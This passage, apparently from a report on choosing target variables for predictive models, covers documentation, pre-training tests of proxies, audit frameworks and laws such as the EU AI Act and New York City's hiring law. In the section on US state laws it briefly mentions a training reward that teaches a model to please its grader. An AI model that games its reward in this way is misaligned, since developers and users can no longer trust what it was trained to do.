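In the other case, a team had labeled the apparent age of people in photographs. The card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable. The team found that the cause was very small images of people, with 30% of the labeled areas taking up less than 1% of the photograph. It added an explanation and charts to the card, which help anyone who might use the labels, although the ages are still missing.

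Both stories come from the people who invented Data Cards, so the examples may be favorable. Neither the stories nor the preregistration sessions compare the targets of teams that kept a record with those of teams that didn't. The stories do suggest that documentation could help by making someone define the label for a reader, which makes a vague label hard to defend.

Most developers write far less than these teams did. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and document them mainly through model cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of the models there. The median card had about 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

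Developers mostly document technical details. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 model cards on 11 topics and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Several topics that matter more for safety appeared in fewer than half. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarizes an older analysis of 159,000 models, which found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets and only 18% reported anything about bias. If a developer doesn't name the training data, a reader is unlikely to be able to work out what the labels were.

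The newest large count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), also found documentation lacking. It used software to turn public model pages into standard inventories of each model's components, and scored 97,940 of them. The average overall score was 54 out of 100. Model card documentation was the weakest of five categories, averaging 19.5% with a median of 16.7%. Automatic scoring can miss information that a developer put in an unexpected place, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

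These counts include many small experiments that nobody will use to make decisions about people, and a bank or hospital may keep better records in private. The counts also can't measure how often developers explain their choice of target, because researchers count the items in the templates, and the templates leave out that explanation. The 11 topics in *AI Transparency Atlas*, for example, include training data and intended use but not the reasons for choosing a label.

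Developers who publish models may benefit from documenting them more fully. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, reports that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. This incentive doesn't apply to a hospital's internal model, which isn't offered for download.

### When forms become a ritual

One objection to a target record is that teams will treat it as paperwork, and Google's experience with dataset cards supports this. Many teams started from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template, which saved time but carried over answers that were wrong for the new data. Teams also deleted questions they considered irrelevant and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. COMPare found the same indifference in medicine, where misleading results can have serious consequences.

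Better wording can help a little. When Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section. The researchers moved these questions to the relevant stages of the work and reworded the template to discourage yes-or-no answers. This suggests that questions about distortions in a target record should come up while the team compares proxies, rather than in an ethics section at the end.

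Arnold and colleagues expect software to fill in most of a FactSheet, which would save work and prevent copying errors. Gebru and colleagues object to automating datasheets because they want dataset creators to think while writing. Each view is right for some entries. Software can record the date, the column name and the exact code that produced the labels more reliably than an analyst can by hand. But if an AI assistant also writes the reasons, the explanation may read well and have nothing to do with how the hospital made its decision.

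COMPare also provides the best reply to the objection. Many researchers had ignored their own plans, and the journals had published the articles anyway. A small group of outsiders could still identify 58 misreported trials because each plan was specific enough to contradict the article. Even a record that its authors neglect can be useful to someone else if it contains statements that could turn out to be false. For example, a short program can check the statement "The label is the total amount paid on claims from January to December" against the training data. "The model predicts patient risk" is too vague for such a check because it fits almost any model.

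Companies can also make later steps depend on the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter an organization's registry without a datasheet. Similarly, a hospital's software could block the main training run unless the label in the code matches the latest approved entry. This check would have caught a team like CarCorp's, whose target kept changing. It would not catch an entry that is precise and up to date but wrong. A rule that only requires a document to exist would also accept a card with 11 characters.

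Someone therefore has to read the record, and that person needs specific instructions. Google at first assigned two expert reviewers to each new Data Card, but their comments were speculative and often gave the teams nothing to act on. Pushkarna and colleagues then had reviewers rate each card on five points, including accountability and risk, and give evidence and a next step for each rating. The comments became more specific, and some led to ideas for improving the datasets themselves. A reviewer of the hospital's record could be given a similarly specific task, such as describing a patient who is very ill but would have a low value on the target.

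## How to test a target before the main model is trained

A team's recorded reasons for choosing a target can be wrong, and several tests can reveal this before the main model is trained. The easiest tests need only the data and people who know where it came from. Others need a better measurement of a few hundred cases, or a rough model that the team builds quickly and throws away.

### Tests that need no model

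The team can begin by tracing how an event becomes a label. Before a hospital counts a chronic condition, the patient has to feel ill, get an appointment and receive the right diagnosis, and a clerk has to enter the code. At each step, the team asks which patients might drop out and whether the hospital's own decisions affect the result.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* includes sample answers for a child welfare hotline, whose staff want to know which children will suffer harm. One candidate target is whether someone reports the child again within six months. Every child has this label, but people sometimes report families where nothing is wrong and overlook children who are suffering. They are also more likely to report poor families and families of color, regardless of the actual risk. Another candidate is whether the authorities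 remove the child from home within two years. The data contain this outcome only for children whose families the agency investigated. A team can learn all this by talking to hotline staff.

Next, the team can compare the label's frequency with outside figures. Suppose 4% of a hospital's patients have a diabetes code, but a health survey of the same area finds diabetes in 10% of adults. The hospital's patients may be unusually healthy, or its doctors may be missing cases. The comparison is more useful when done separately for each group, because too many labels in one group can cancel out too few in another.

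Such a check can also reveal that the training data come from the wrong population. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about releasing defendants before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some places using the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the training data. The tool's risk thresholds therefore cause too many people to be detained there.

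The team can also ask experts to judge a sample of cases without showing them the labels. The sample should include cases with low and missing labels as well as high ones, since a proxy for need often misses people who are in need. Two experts should judge each case independently. If they often disagree, the team may not have defined the construct clearly enough to measure it.

Experts who only read the files will miss whatever the files leave out. A physician looking at billing codes can spot a wrong code but not an illness that nobody diagnosed. Someone has to interview or examine the patients to find undiagnosed illnesses.

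### Comparing the proxy with a better measure

In the sample target record, the invented hospital promised such interviews. Nurses would rate 300 patients' need from 1 to 5, and the hospital would reconsider its target if ratings differed by half a point or more between groups with the same number of flare-ups. Whether 300 patients are enough depends on how the hospital picks them.

Suppose the nurses rate 150 patients from each of two groups, chosen so that both groups have the same numbers of flare-ups. The average rating is 2.9 in group A and 3.3 in group B, a gap of 0.4. The ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2. The 95% margin of error for the gap is then

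1.96 × 1.2 × √(1/150 + 1/150) = 0.27

The confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.67. The label probably understates need in group B, but the hospital can't tell whether the true gap is above or below its limit of half a point.

The rule in the record also has a weakness. If the true gap is exactly half a point, the measured gap will fall below the limit about half the time, however many patients the nurses rate. A stricter rule would accept the target only if the whole confidence interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows how this rule works with different samples when group B makes up 12% of the hospital's patients.

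| Patients rated | Margin of error | Interval for a measured gap of 0.4 | Chance of accepting a target with no true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random (about 36 from group B) | 0.42 | −0.02 to 0.82 | 30% |
| 150 from each group | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.67 | 90% |
| 277 from each group | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | Over 99% |

A random sample of 300 is nearly useless here because it contains so few people from the smaller group. Sampling equal numbers from each group solves most of the problem without a larger sample. But if the true gap is around 0.4 points, the hospital would need about 1,100 patients from each group to show that the gap is under 0.5, so it would do better to look for another target.

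Equal sampling has a drawback if the hospital also wants to describe its patients as a whole, because it then has to give group A's ratings more weight. The 300 weighted ratings contain about as much information as 190 from a random sample. The 190 is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each rating. When good labels require slow human review, *proxymate* recommends several checks, including the effective sample size and whether the reviewed cases resemble the rest. If the real outcome is merely slow to arrive, the tool instead recommends checking whether the proxy and the outcome change together.

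A better measure can still be biased. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) examines what can be inferred from a second measure when comparing people with the same model score. If the second measure is nurses' ratings, and these depend only on need and chance, a gap in ratings between groups means there is a gap in need. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence of equal need, because noisy ratings can hide a real difference. If nurses tend to rate one group lower at the same level of need, neither inference is reliable.

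The logic reverses if the second measure causes the construct instead of resulting from it. Equal values of the measure then imply equal need, provided that group membership has no other influence on need, but a gap is weaker evidence of unequal need. A team should therefore decide which kind of measure it has before looking at the results.

### Comparing targets with a throwaway model

A team with two or three plausible targets can train a simple model on each, using the same features, and compare the people selected. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and 300 places. If two models each select 300 patients and agree on 180, the choice of target changes the outcome for 240 people. They are only 2.4% of all patients, but 120 of the 300 places, or 40%, go to someone different.

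Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, developed a way to measure this effect. They used the partly synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues released after their audit. Like the audit, they trained models on total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. They then combined the three predictions into one score:

score = a₁ × predicted cost + a₂ × predicted avoidable cost + a₃ × predicted conditions

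The weights add up to 1, and the predictions have to be on a common scale. With linear regression, averaging the predictions gives the same result as training on the average of the targets. A team can therefore try any set of weights without training another model.

Some organizations already use such scores. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which helps decide which homeless people get housing first, adds up a person's predicted chances of a mental hospital stay, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits.

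For nearly 5% of patients, the weights determined whether they were selected. The researchers compared this with using a slightly less accurate model of a single target, which could change about 2% of selections for total cost and just over 1% for chronic conditions. The figures may not be fully comparable, because the formula cited for the single-target figures counts only selected patients. Still, they suggest that a team may make more difference by reconsidering its target than by adjusting its model.

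The researchers also looked for patients selected under every set of weights. When the top 10% got a place, these patients filled more than half of the places. The team can be fairly confident in selecting them, as long as its candidate targets don't all share a fault. Its experts can then focus on the patients whose selection depends on the target and judge which of them need care most.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues then searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found 0.05 for cost, 0 for avoidable cost and 0.95 for conditions. The search shows how far a hospital could reduce a disparity by changing the weights, but the resulting score isn't necessarily a better measure of need. The method also assumes that every candidate target is reasonable. If one is badly biased, the team should drop it rather than give it a small weight.

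A rough model like this might take a day or two with data the team already has. At that point nobody has tuned the main model, signed a contract or promised results to managers, so the target is still easy to change. The celiac project was already well under way when its flaw was discovered.

But prototypes also produce accuracy figures, which can tempt a team to pick whichever target is easiest to predict. Guerdan and colleagues found data scientists swapping targets for this reason, and the students in Guo and colleagues' experiment drifted toward predictable proxies without noticing. To guard against this, a team can rank the candidates by the evidence from experts and the better measure before anyone sees the accuracy figures. It can also test every prototype on all the candidate outcomes, so that no target wins simply because the team used it for testing.

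A prototype's accuracy can also be misleading. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that use electrocardiograms to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. It examines how recording outcomes for only some patients can make a target look predictable among those patients, even when electrocardiograms contain little information about it. If the labels depend on who was tested, a prototype's good score is a weak reason to prefer that target.

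### A test for predicting the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* distinguishes permissible proxies, such as grades, from impermissible ones, such as race, and uses the distinction in a statistical test for yes-or-no outcomes. The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as one of the permissible ones. Rejecting this hypothesis counts as evidence in the model's favor.

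The test has four steps:

1. For each outcome, the analyst uses some of the held-out cases to fit a curve that turns the model's score into a probability of that outcome. This is called Platt scaling.
2. On the remaining cases, the analyst computes the loss for every outcome and every person.
3. If there is one permissible proxy, the analyst subtracts its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person. A standard test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, shows whether the differences tend to be positive.
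4. If there are several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks the losses for each person from lowest to highest and averages the rank of the impermissible proxy. Randomly shuffling each person's losses many times shows how often chance alone would produce an average that high.

With three permissible proxies there are four ranks, so chance would give an average of 2.5.

The main example uses records of US law students. A model uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year law school grades will be above the median. The permissible proxies are first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The test uses a quarter of the records.

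| Impermissible proxy | Students for whom it was predicted best | Students for whom it was predicted worst | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.4% | 45.7% | Near 0 | Pass |
| Race (white or not) | 91% | 5% | Near 1 | Inconclusive |

The paper takes the second row as a sign that the model is better at predicting race than academic success. But 93% of the students in the data are white, which makes race easy to guess. A model with no information about individual students could give everyone a 93% chance of being white, for an average log loss of 0.25. For an outcome that is true of half the students, its lowest possible average log loss would be 0.69. It would therefore seem to predict race better than academic success, and Platt scaling doesn't remove this advantage.

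The researcher trained a second model to hide information about race. Its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race, compared with 0.39 for the original, but it did no better on the test, which points to the same problem.

The original model's AUC is better evidence against it, because an uninformative model has an AUC of 0.5 however common the outcome is. The AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for the bar exam and 0.63 for first-year grades. The concern about race is therefore justified, although the p-value is not a good reason for it. A team could fix the test by measuring how far each loss falls below the loss from a constant guess.

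The version with several proxies can also pass a model that fits the null hypothesis. If the impermissible proxy always ranks third out of four, its average rank is 3, and with enough cases the model passes, although it predicts one of the permissible outcomes even worse. Running the simpler version for each permissible proxy would catch this.

The paper also tests COMPAS, with a new arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The score did not pass for being under 25 (p near 1) or for being Black (p = 0.0255). The second result just missed the limit of 0.025, half the usual 0.05 because there were two tests. Youth is the less common outcome here, so the first result may partly reflect how easy youth is to guess. But the AUCs were very close: 0.70 for arrest, 0.69 for youth and 0.68 for race. Even a clear pass would not have settled whether arrests are a good measure of crime.

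All of this assumes a trained model, so a team that wants to use the test early has to apply it to a prototype. The team should list every prototype and impermissible proxy in advance and correct for the number of tests. An inconclusive result may only mean that the sample was too small, so the team should first collect more test data. If the result is still inconclusive, the paper advises going back to the problem formulation and warns against adjusting the features or proxies until something passes. If a prototype trained on another target does pass, the original target may have been the problem.

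### Review procedures

Someone has to organize these tests and act on the results. The article with the child welfare answers sketches a set of questions for this purpose. Respondents first describe the decision. They then say what they would ask an oracle that knew the future, for example whether a child will suffer harm in the next year. They list the outcomes in their data and explain how, and for whom, each one differs from the oracle's answer. Later questions cover the features, the population and the expected benefits of a model.

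The oracle question is useful because it makes people state the construct before they look at the available columns. By contrast, the Oracle Test described earlier starts from a proxy the team has already picked. Developers, managers, purchasing staff, frontline workers and community members could take part, and an independent board could review the answers, as ethics boards do for medical research. The procedure is only an outline. Its designers had not tried it in practice and expected to revise it with the people who would use it.

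*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a broader framework for audits by a company's own staff. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR).

| Stage | Who takes part | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors, independent experts and people from marginalized groups; the product team supplies its plans | An ethical review of the proposed use and an assessment of its social impact |
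| Mapping | Auditors, who interview engineers and product staff | A map of who is involved, a study of how the team makes decisions and a first list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Engineers supply documents and auditors check them | A checklist, datasheets and model cards |
| Testing | Auditors | Results of attempts to make the system fail, and a chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
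| Reflection | Auditors and engineers | A plan to reduce the risks, a file on the system's history and a summary report |

A review of the target fits best into the scoping and mapping stages, since the later stages assume a model that auditors can test. The interviews are a good time to trace the labels, because Raji and colleagues tell auditors to notice what the team's metrics leave out. But the framework doesn't focus on validity, so auditors would have to add questions like the ones above. A full audit could also be too expensive for a small public agency.

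Raji and colleagues illustrate the framework with an invented consulting firm whose client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. During mapping, the auditors recognize that false alarms could break up families and missed cases could lead to a child's death. Yet canceling the project comes up only in the last stage, after testing. A firm could make that decision much earlier if it knew that no available label measured harm well.

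Internal auditors have better access to data and staff than outsiders do, but they work for the company whose project they are judging. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes independence difficult and see internal audits as only one of several checks.

### When no target is good enough

Sometimes every candidate fails. A team then has to decide whether to collect better data, redesign the task or do without a model.

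Wang and colleagues argue that the starting assumption should be not to use predictive optimization, their term for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and studied eight important ones, including COMPAS and Optum's Impact Pro. They checked each of the eight for seven shortcomings and found at least partial evidence of all seven in every system.

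One of the seven problems Wang and colleagues identify in predictive systems is a mismatch between the target and the construct, which they consider unavoidable to some degree. Social scientists also use imperfect proxies, but they mostly study averages, whereas these systems are used to make decisions about individuals. A mismatch undermines developers' claims of accuracy and, if it differs between groups, their claims of fairness. Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to prove that a system is justified, instead of leaving critics to prove that it does harm.

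They accept that the standard of justification should depend on the stakes. A travel agency that predicts who might want a vacation needs little justification, while a court that detains people needs a great deal, because the consequences are severe and defendants can't take their case elsewhere. Their alternatives to prediction include simple published rules and lotteries among everyone who meets minimum requirements. A lottery would suit a care program with far more eligible patients than places, but it would be a poor way to set bail.

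One objection is that people use proxies too. A judge without a risk score still guesses from a defendant's record and manner. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and often biased, and that agencies rarely test whether their rules work. They reply that agencies could test their rules, and that simple formulas staff can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning.

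Liu and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, recommend comparing a model with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning how an organization would decide without one. They cite research on US housing vouchers, which found that priority categories mixed traditional ideas about who deserves help with local ties and health needs. Nobody had derived the categories from a clear goal. An agency that rejected every imperfect target could keep existing rules that are no better.

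The results of prediction tools vary. In a randomized trial at Georgia State University, an advising program that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropouts suggested little or no benefit. After New Jersey introduced risk scores in 2017, it jailed far fewer people before trial, but broader reforms make it hard to know how much the scores contributed.

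The objection is a good reason to test the existing procedure alongside the model, but it doesn't show that the model is better. Wang and colleagues are right that developers should supply the evidence, since they choose the target and have the data. At the invented hospital, nurses could rate the needs of some patients whom doctors referred without a score and some whom the prototype selected. If the prototype's patients don't have clearly greater need, the hospital has little reason to build the full model.

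## What impact assessments and laws ask about the target

Teams that record their target, test it and let an outsider reject it usually do so by choice, but some governments now require documents about AI systems before or during their use. Such a requirement can catch a bad target early only if the team must explain why the quantity it predicts is a good measure of what it wants. The team must do this while the target is still easy to change, and someone with the power to stop the project must read the explanation. None of the main laws or impact assessments meets all three conditions.

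### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, counts 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives their full wording. Several questions come close to asking about the target. The table shows how an invented agency that ranks patients for a care program by predicted cost could truthfully answer five of them.

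| Question (shortened) | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What client needs will the system address? | Patients with complex illnesses need someone to coordinate their care. |
| What trade-offs between client interests and program objectives have you considered? | The program has places for only 3% of patients. |
| Why did you choose the model? | It was the most accurate of the four we tested. |
| What output does the system produce? | A score based on each patient's expected cost next year. |
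| Could any variables be proxies for protected characteristics? | We checked, and removed postal codes. |

A careful reader might notice that the first answer is about illness and the fourth is about money, but no question requires the agency to connect them. In the last question, "proxies" means features that reveal a protected characteristic, not stand-ins for a construct. The agency must also state whether it considered alternatives without automation, but not whether it considered other targets. It could mention unequal spending when asked about biases in the training data, if it already suspects the problem.

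The assessment's timing suits a review of the target better than its questions do. Departments should complete it at the start of the design phase, when a target is easy to change, and again before the system goes into production. But they publish only the second version, so outsiders may not learn that a department changed its target in between. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which requires the assessment, does not apply to systems in test environments.

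The answers produce a risk score of up to 169 points, which places the project in one of four impact levels. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for reducing risks can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a project with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is in Level III, "high impact". The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which moves it to Level II.

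The level determines who, if anyone, must approve a system before it operates. The two lower levels need no approval, Level III needs approval from the department's most senior official, and Level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. No question is about the target, so switching from predicted cost to predicted illness would change the score only if it changed one of the answers. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing about a risk can lower a project's score.

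Published assessments show how little a department may have to explain. One of them, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, lists a backlog of cases and lower transaction costs among its reasons for automation. Another, from Public Services and Procurement Canada, lists a backlog, better decisions and innovation. Neither system needed approval to operate. These reasons, which come from a list of checkboxes, explain why a department wanted automation but not why its model should predict one outcome instead of another.

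Two examples can't represent every published assessment, but government staff have also seen weaknesses in the process. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which staff wrote for a consultation, lists reasons for automation, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges and risks.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has wording much closer to construct validity. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, developers of these systems must address their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent" when they manage their data. They must also consider the original reason for collecting any personal data, and whether the data suit the purpose.

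Article 10 doesn't explicitly require a comparison with a better measure, so the developer of a model that predicts health care cost could simply state that higher spending indicates greater need. The article does require data to be relevant and, as far as possible, free of errors in view of the system's purpose. A regulator could argue that a label with a large bias against one group fails this test, though a developer might reply that every bill was recorded correctly.

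The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the developer's technical documentation to include the system's intended purpose, "what the system is designed to optimise for", and the reasons and assumptions behind key design choices. Developers must also explain why their performance metrics are appropriate and, where relevant, how they labeled the data. Documentation for Impact Pro, the cost model in the Obermeyer audit, would have included both the purpose of finding patients with complex needs and the goal of predicting total medical spending. The Canadian form does not pair a system's purpose with what it is designed to optimise for.

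Annex IV doesn't require developers to list the targets they rejected, and its phrase "optimise for" is ambiguous. A developer could answer "the smallest squared error", which is true of many models and doesn't reveal what they predict.

The documentation also comes late, because a developer only has to complete it before selling the system or putting it into use, which can be long after training. For some systems, an independent body checks the documentation before release, but for most uses outside regulated products, such as hiring, developers assess their own compliance. National authorities can ask to see the documentation and can order a developer to correct or withdraw a system, but they may not read it until someone complains.

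Article 27 requires a separate assessment from certain organizations that use high-risk systems. These are mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score people's credit or price their life or health insurance. Before first use, they have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the authority that supervises the market. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six required contents:

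- how the organization will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- what specific harms those groups face
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organization will do if the harms occur

The list does not include the target variable. An organization could discover a badly chosen target while considering harms, but it has to rely partly on information from the developer.

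Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that public authorities may go further than these six items. On this reading, the act fixes developers' duties across the EU, so member states have little room to add to them. But it sets only a minimum for public authorities' assessments and doesn't oblige them to use any system. A city could insist on seeing evidence for the target, and a developer could not use EU law to challenge the city's refusal of the system. This is a legal scholar's interpretation, not a court ruling. If it is right, a public buyer has more power to reject a bad target than the text of Article 27 suggests.

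None of these rules for high-risk systems applied yet in December 2026. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Union postponed them in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026. The current dates are:

- December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, education and credit
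- August 2, 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices
- August 2, 2030 for systems meant for public authorities that are already on the market or in use when the rules begin to apply

The regulation places the 2030 date in a paragraph about existing systems, though Cooley's summary presents it as a deadline for all systems intended for public authorities. Existing systems not intended for public authorities are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Replacing a bad target in one of these systems might therefore bring it under the act, which gives the company a reason to keep the bad target.

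The act already requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to document what the model is "designed to optimise for" and the reasons for key design choices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. This duty began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office can request the documents, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. Full documentation would describe the reward signals and their weights, which OpenAI left out of its public accounts of the GPT-4o update. But the public has no right to see the documentation, and the words "as applicable" in the annex give developers some room to be brief.

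### Other rules and standards

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms the main criteria their recommendation systems use and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". X could comply in part by explaining why a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Saying only that it favors posts likely to interest the user would reveal much less. The largest platforms also have to assess each year whether the design of their recommendation systems contributes to risks such as harm to children, and pay for an independent audit.

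In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before using it. An agency has to describe the intended purpose and expected benefit and judge whether the data are appropriate. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system has to review the assessment. An official could use the data requirement to challenge a target, but the memorandum doesn't specifically address the choice of target.

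A federal rule on health record software required developers, from January 2025, to describe the predictive tools they supply with certified products. The description had to include the "value that the intervention produces as an output". A truthful developer would therefore have to disclose that a "risk score" predicts cost, a fact that the manager in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* didn't know. Developers didn't have to justify their choice of target. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the disclosure requirement.

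Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a system's rationale, data, risks and owner (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*). ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives voluntary guidance on impact assessments. It covers a system's intended uses, data, model and affected groups, and a team could discuss the target variable under any of these.

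| Instrument | Closest item to the target | When | Who sees the answer | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Client needs; reasons for choosing the model | Start of design and before production | Officials; the public sees the final version | Senior official or ministers, at the two higher levels |
| AI Act, Article 10 and Annex IV | What the data are "supposed to measure"; what the system is "designed to optimise for" | Before sale or use, from December 2027 | Regulators; sometimes an independent body | Regulators |
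| AI Act, Article 27 | Harms to affected groups | Before first use, from December 2027 | Regulators receive the results | The organization using it; regulators |
| AI Act, Annex XI | What the model is "designed to optimise for" | Since August 2025 | AI Office, on request | European Commission |
| Digital Services Act | Main ranking criteria and reasons for their importance | At all times | Users | Regulators can order changes and impose fines |
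| US agency memorandum | Purpose, benefit and suitability of the data | Before use | Agency staff | The agency |
| US health software rule | What value the tool produces | When the developer supplies the tool | Hospitals using the software | The hospital, by not using the tool |
| New York City's hiring law | None; selection rates by sex and race | Within the year before use | The public sees a summary | Nobody, on the basis of the results |
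| UK transparency standard | Rationale for the system | Usually around the start of use | The public | Nobody, under the standard |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Intended uses, data and model | The organization decides | The organization decides | The organization |

Three US state laws apply to the developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish its intended uses and summarize their risk assessments. The law doesn't require them to disclose what reward they used in training. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 similarly mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison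 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These main duties don't include explaining a training objective. The omission is notable because a reward that trains a model to please its grader could contribute to the risks these laws address. A developer could still describe its checks for reward-seeking in its safety framework, and an auditor could then ask for the results.

### Auditing outputs in New York City

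New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools only if an independent auditor has checked them within the past year. The audit examines the finished model's outputs but not the model's purpose. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is the share of that group selected divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

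This calculation has an advantage over a test of accuracy because it doesn't use labels. If an employer trains a model on biased performance reviews, the model may match the reviews perfectly and still have a low impact ratio for women. The auditor can see the disparity but can't tell from the ratio alone whether the target, the features or real differences between applicants caused it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

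A bad target can also produce a reassuring ratio. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients made up 11.9% of their sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. If 3% of all patients were above it, the selection rates were

Black patients: 3% × 17.7 / 11.9 = 4.5%

white patients: 3% × 82.3 / 88.1 = 2.8%

The impact ratio is 1 for Black patients and 0.63 for white patients. An auditor who followed New York's method would have concluded that the score disadvantaged white patients, although Black patients with the same score were sicker. The ratio compares the share of each group that a model selects, but the groups here differed in the share that needed help.

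Few employers have published these audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers have to give to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. An employer might also drop a tool, or claim that it plays only a minor part in decisions, to avoid publishing a poor result.

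Enforcement has also been weak. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller (2025) examined how the city's consumer protection department checked 32 companies. The department had found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Adding a question about the target to this law would achieve little if most employers did not publish the answer.

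### Hospital reviews at Stanford

Stanford Health Care uses a process called FURM (Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models) to review AI tools before adopting them. The process consists of an ethical assessment, a simulation of how useful the tool would be, an estimate of its costs, and monitoring. The simulation is relevant to the choice of target because predicting a target accurately may not help anyone make a better decision.

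*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) describes the ethical assessments of three tools. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the reviewers spoke to 28 patients, clinicians and developers, 20 individually and 8 in two patient focus groups. They asked, for example, whether some patients were more likely than others to be harmed, and whether people had concerns about how the model was trained.

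| Tool | What it predicts | Purpose | A concern from the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Whether the next laboratory result will be stable | Avoid tests of little value | Some patients with stable results still need monitoring |
| HeartRead | Whether an electrocardiogram suggests a rare heart disease | Choose patients for a heart scan | The heart signals of healthy young Black athletes can resemble the disease |
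| SendOff | Return to the hospital within 30 days | Choose patients for help with going home | Patients with limited English may misunderstand their instructions |

The interviews identified 11 groups at risk of unfair treatment: six for LabAlert, one for HeartRead and four for SendOff. Most were groups that an audit by race and sex would miss, such as patients on dialysis. Patients with limited English did not appear as a group in any of the 73 published studies of fairness in health care AI that the researchers reviewed.

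One concern about LabAlert is its choice of target. LabAlert assigns little value to a test if the result is likely to be stable. A clinician described a patient who has recently had internal bleeding and is starting to take blood thinners again. Even if the patient's hemoglobin has been stable, doctors want to keep testing it for several days, because a drop would be rare but dangerous and would mean that the bleeding had returned. The model could predict stability very accurately and still advise against a test that this patient needs.

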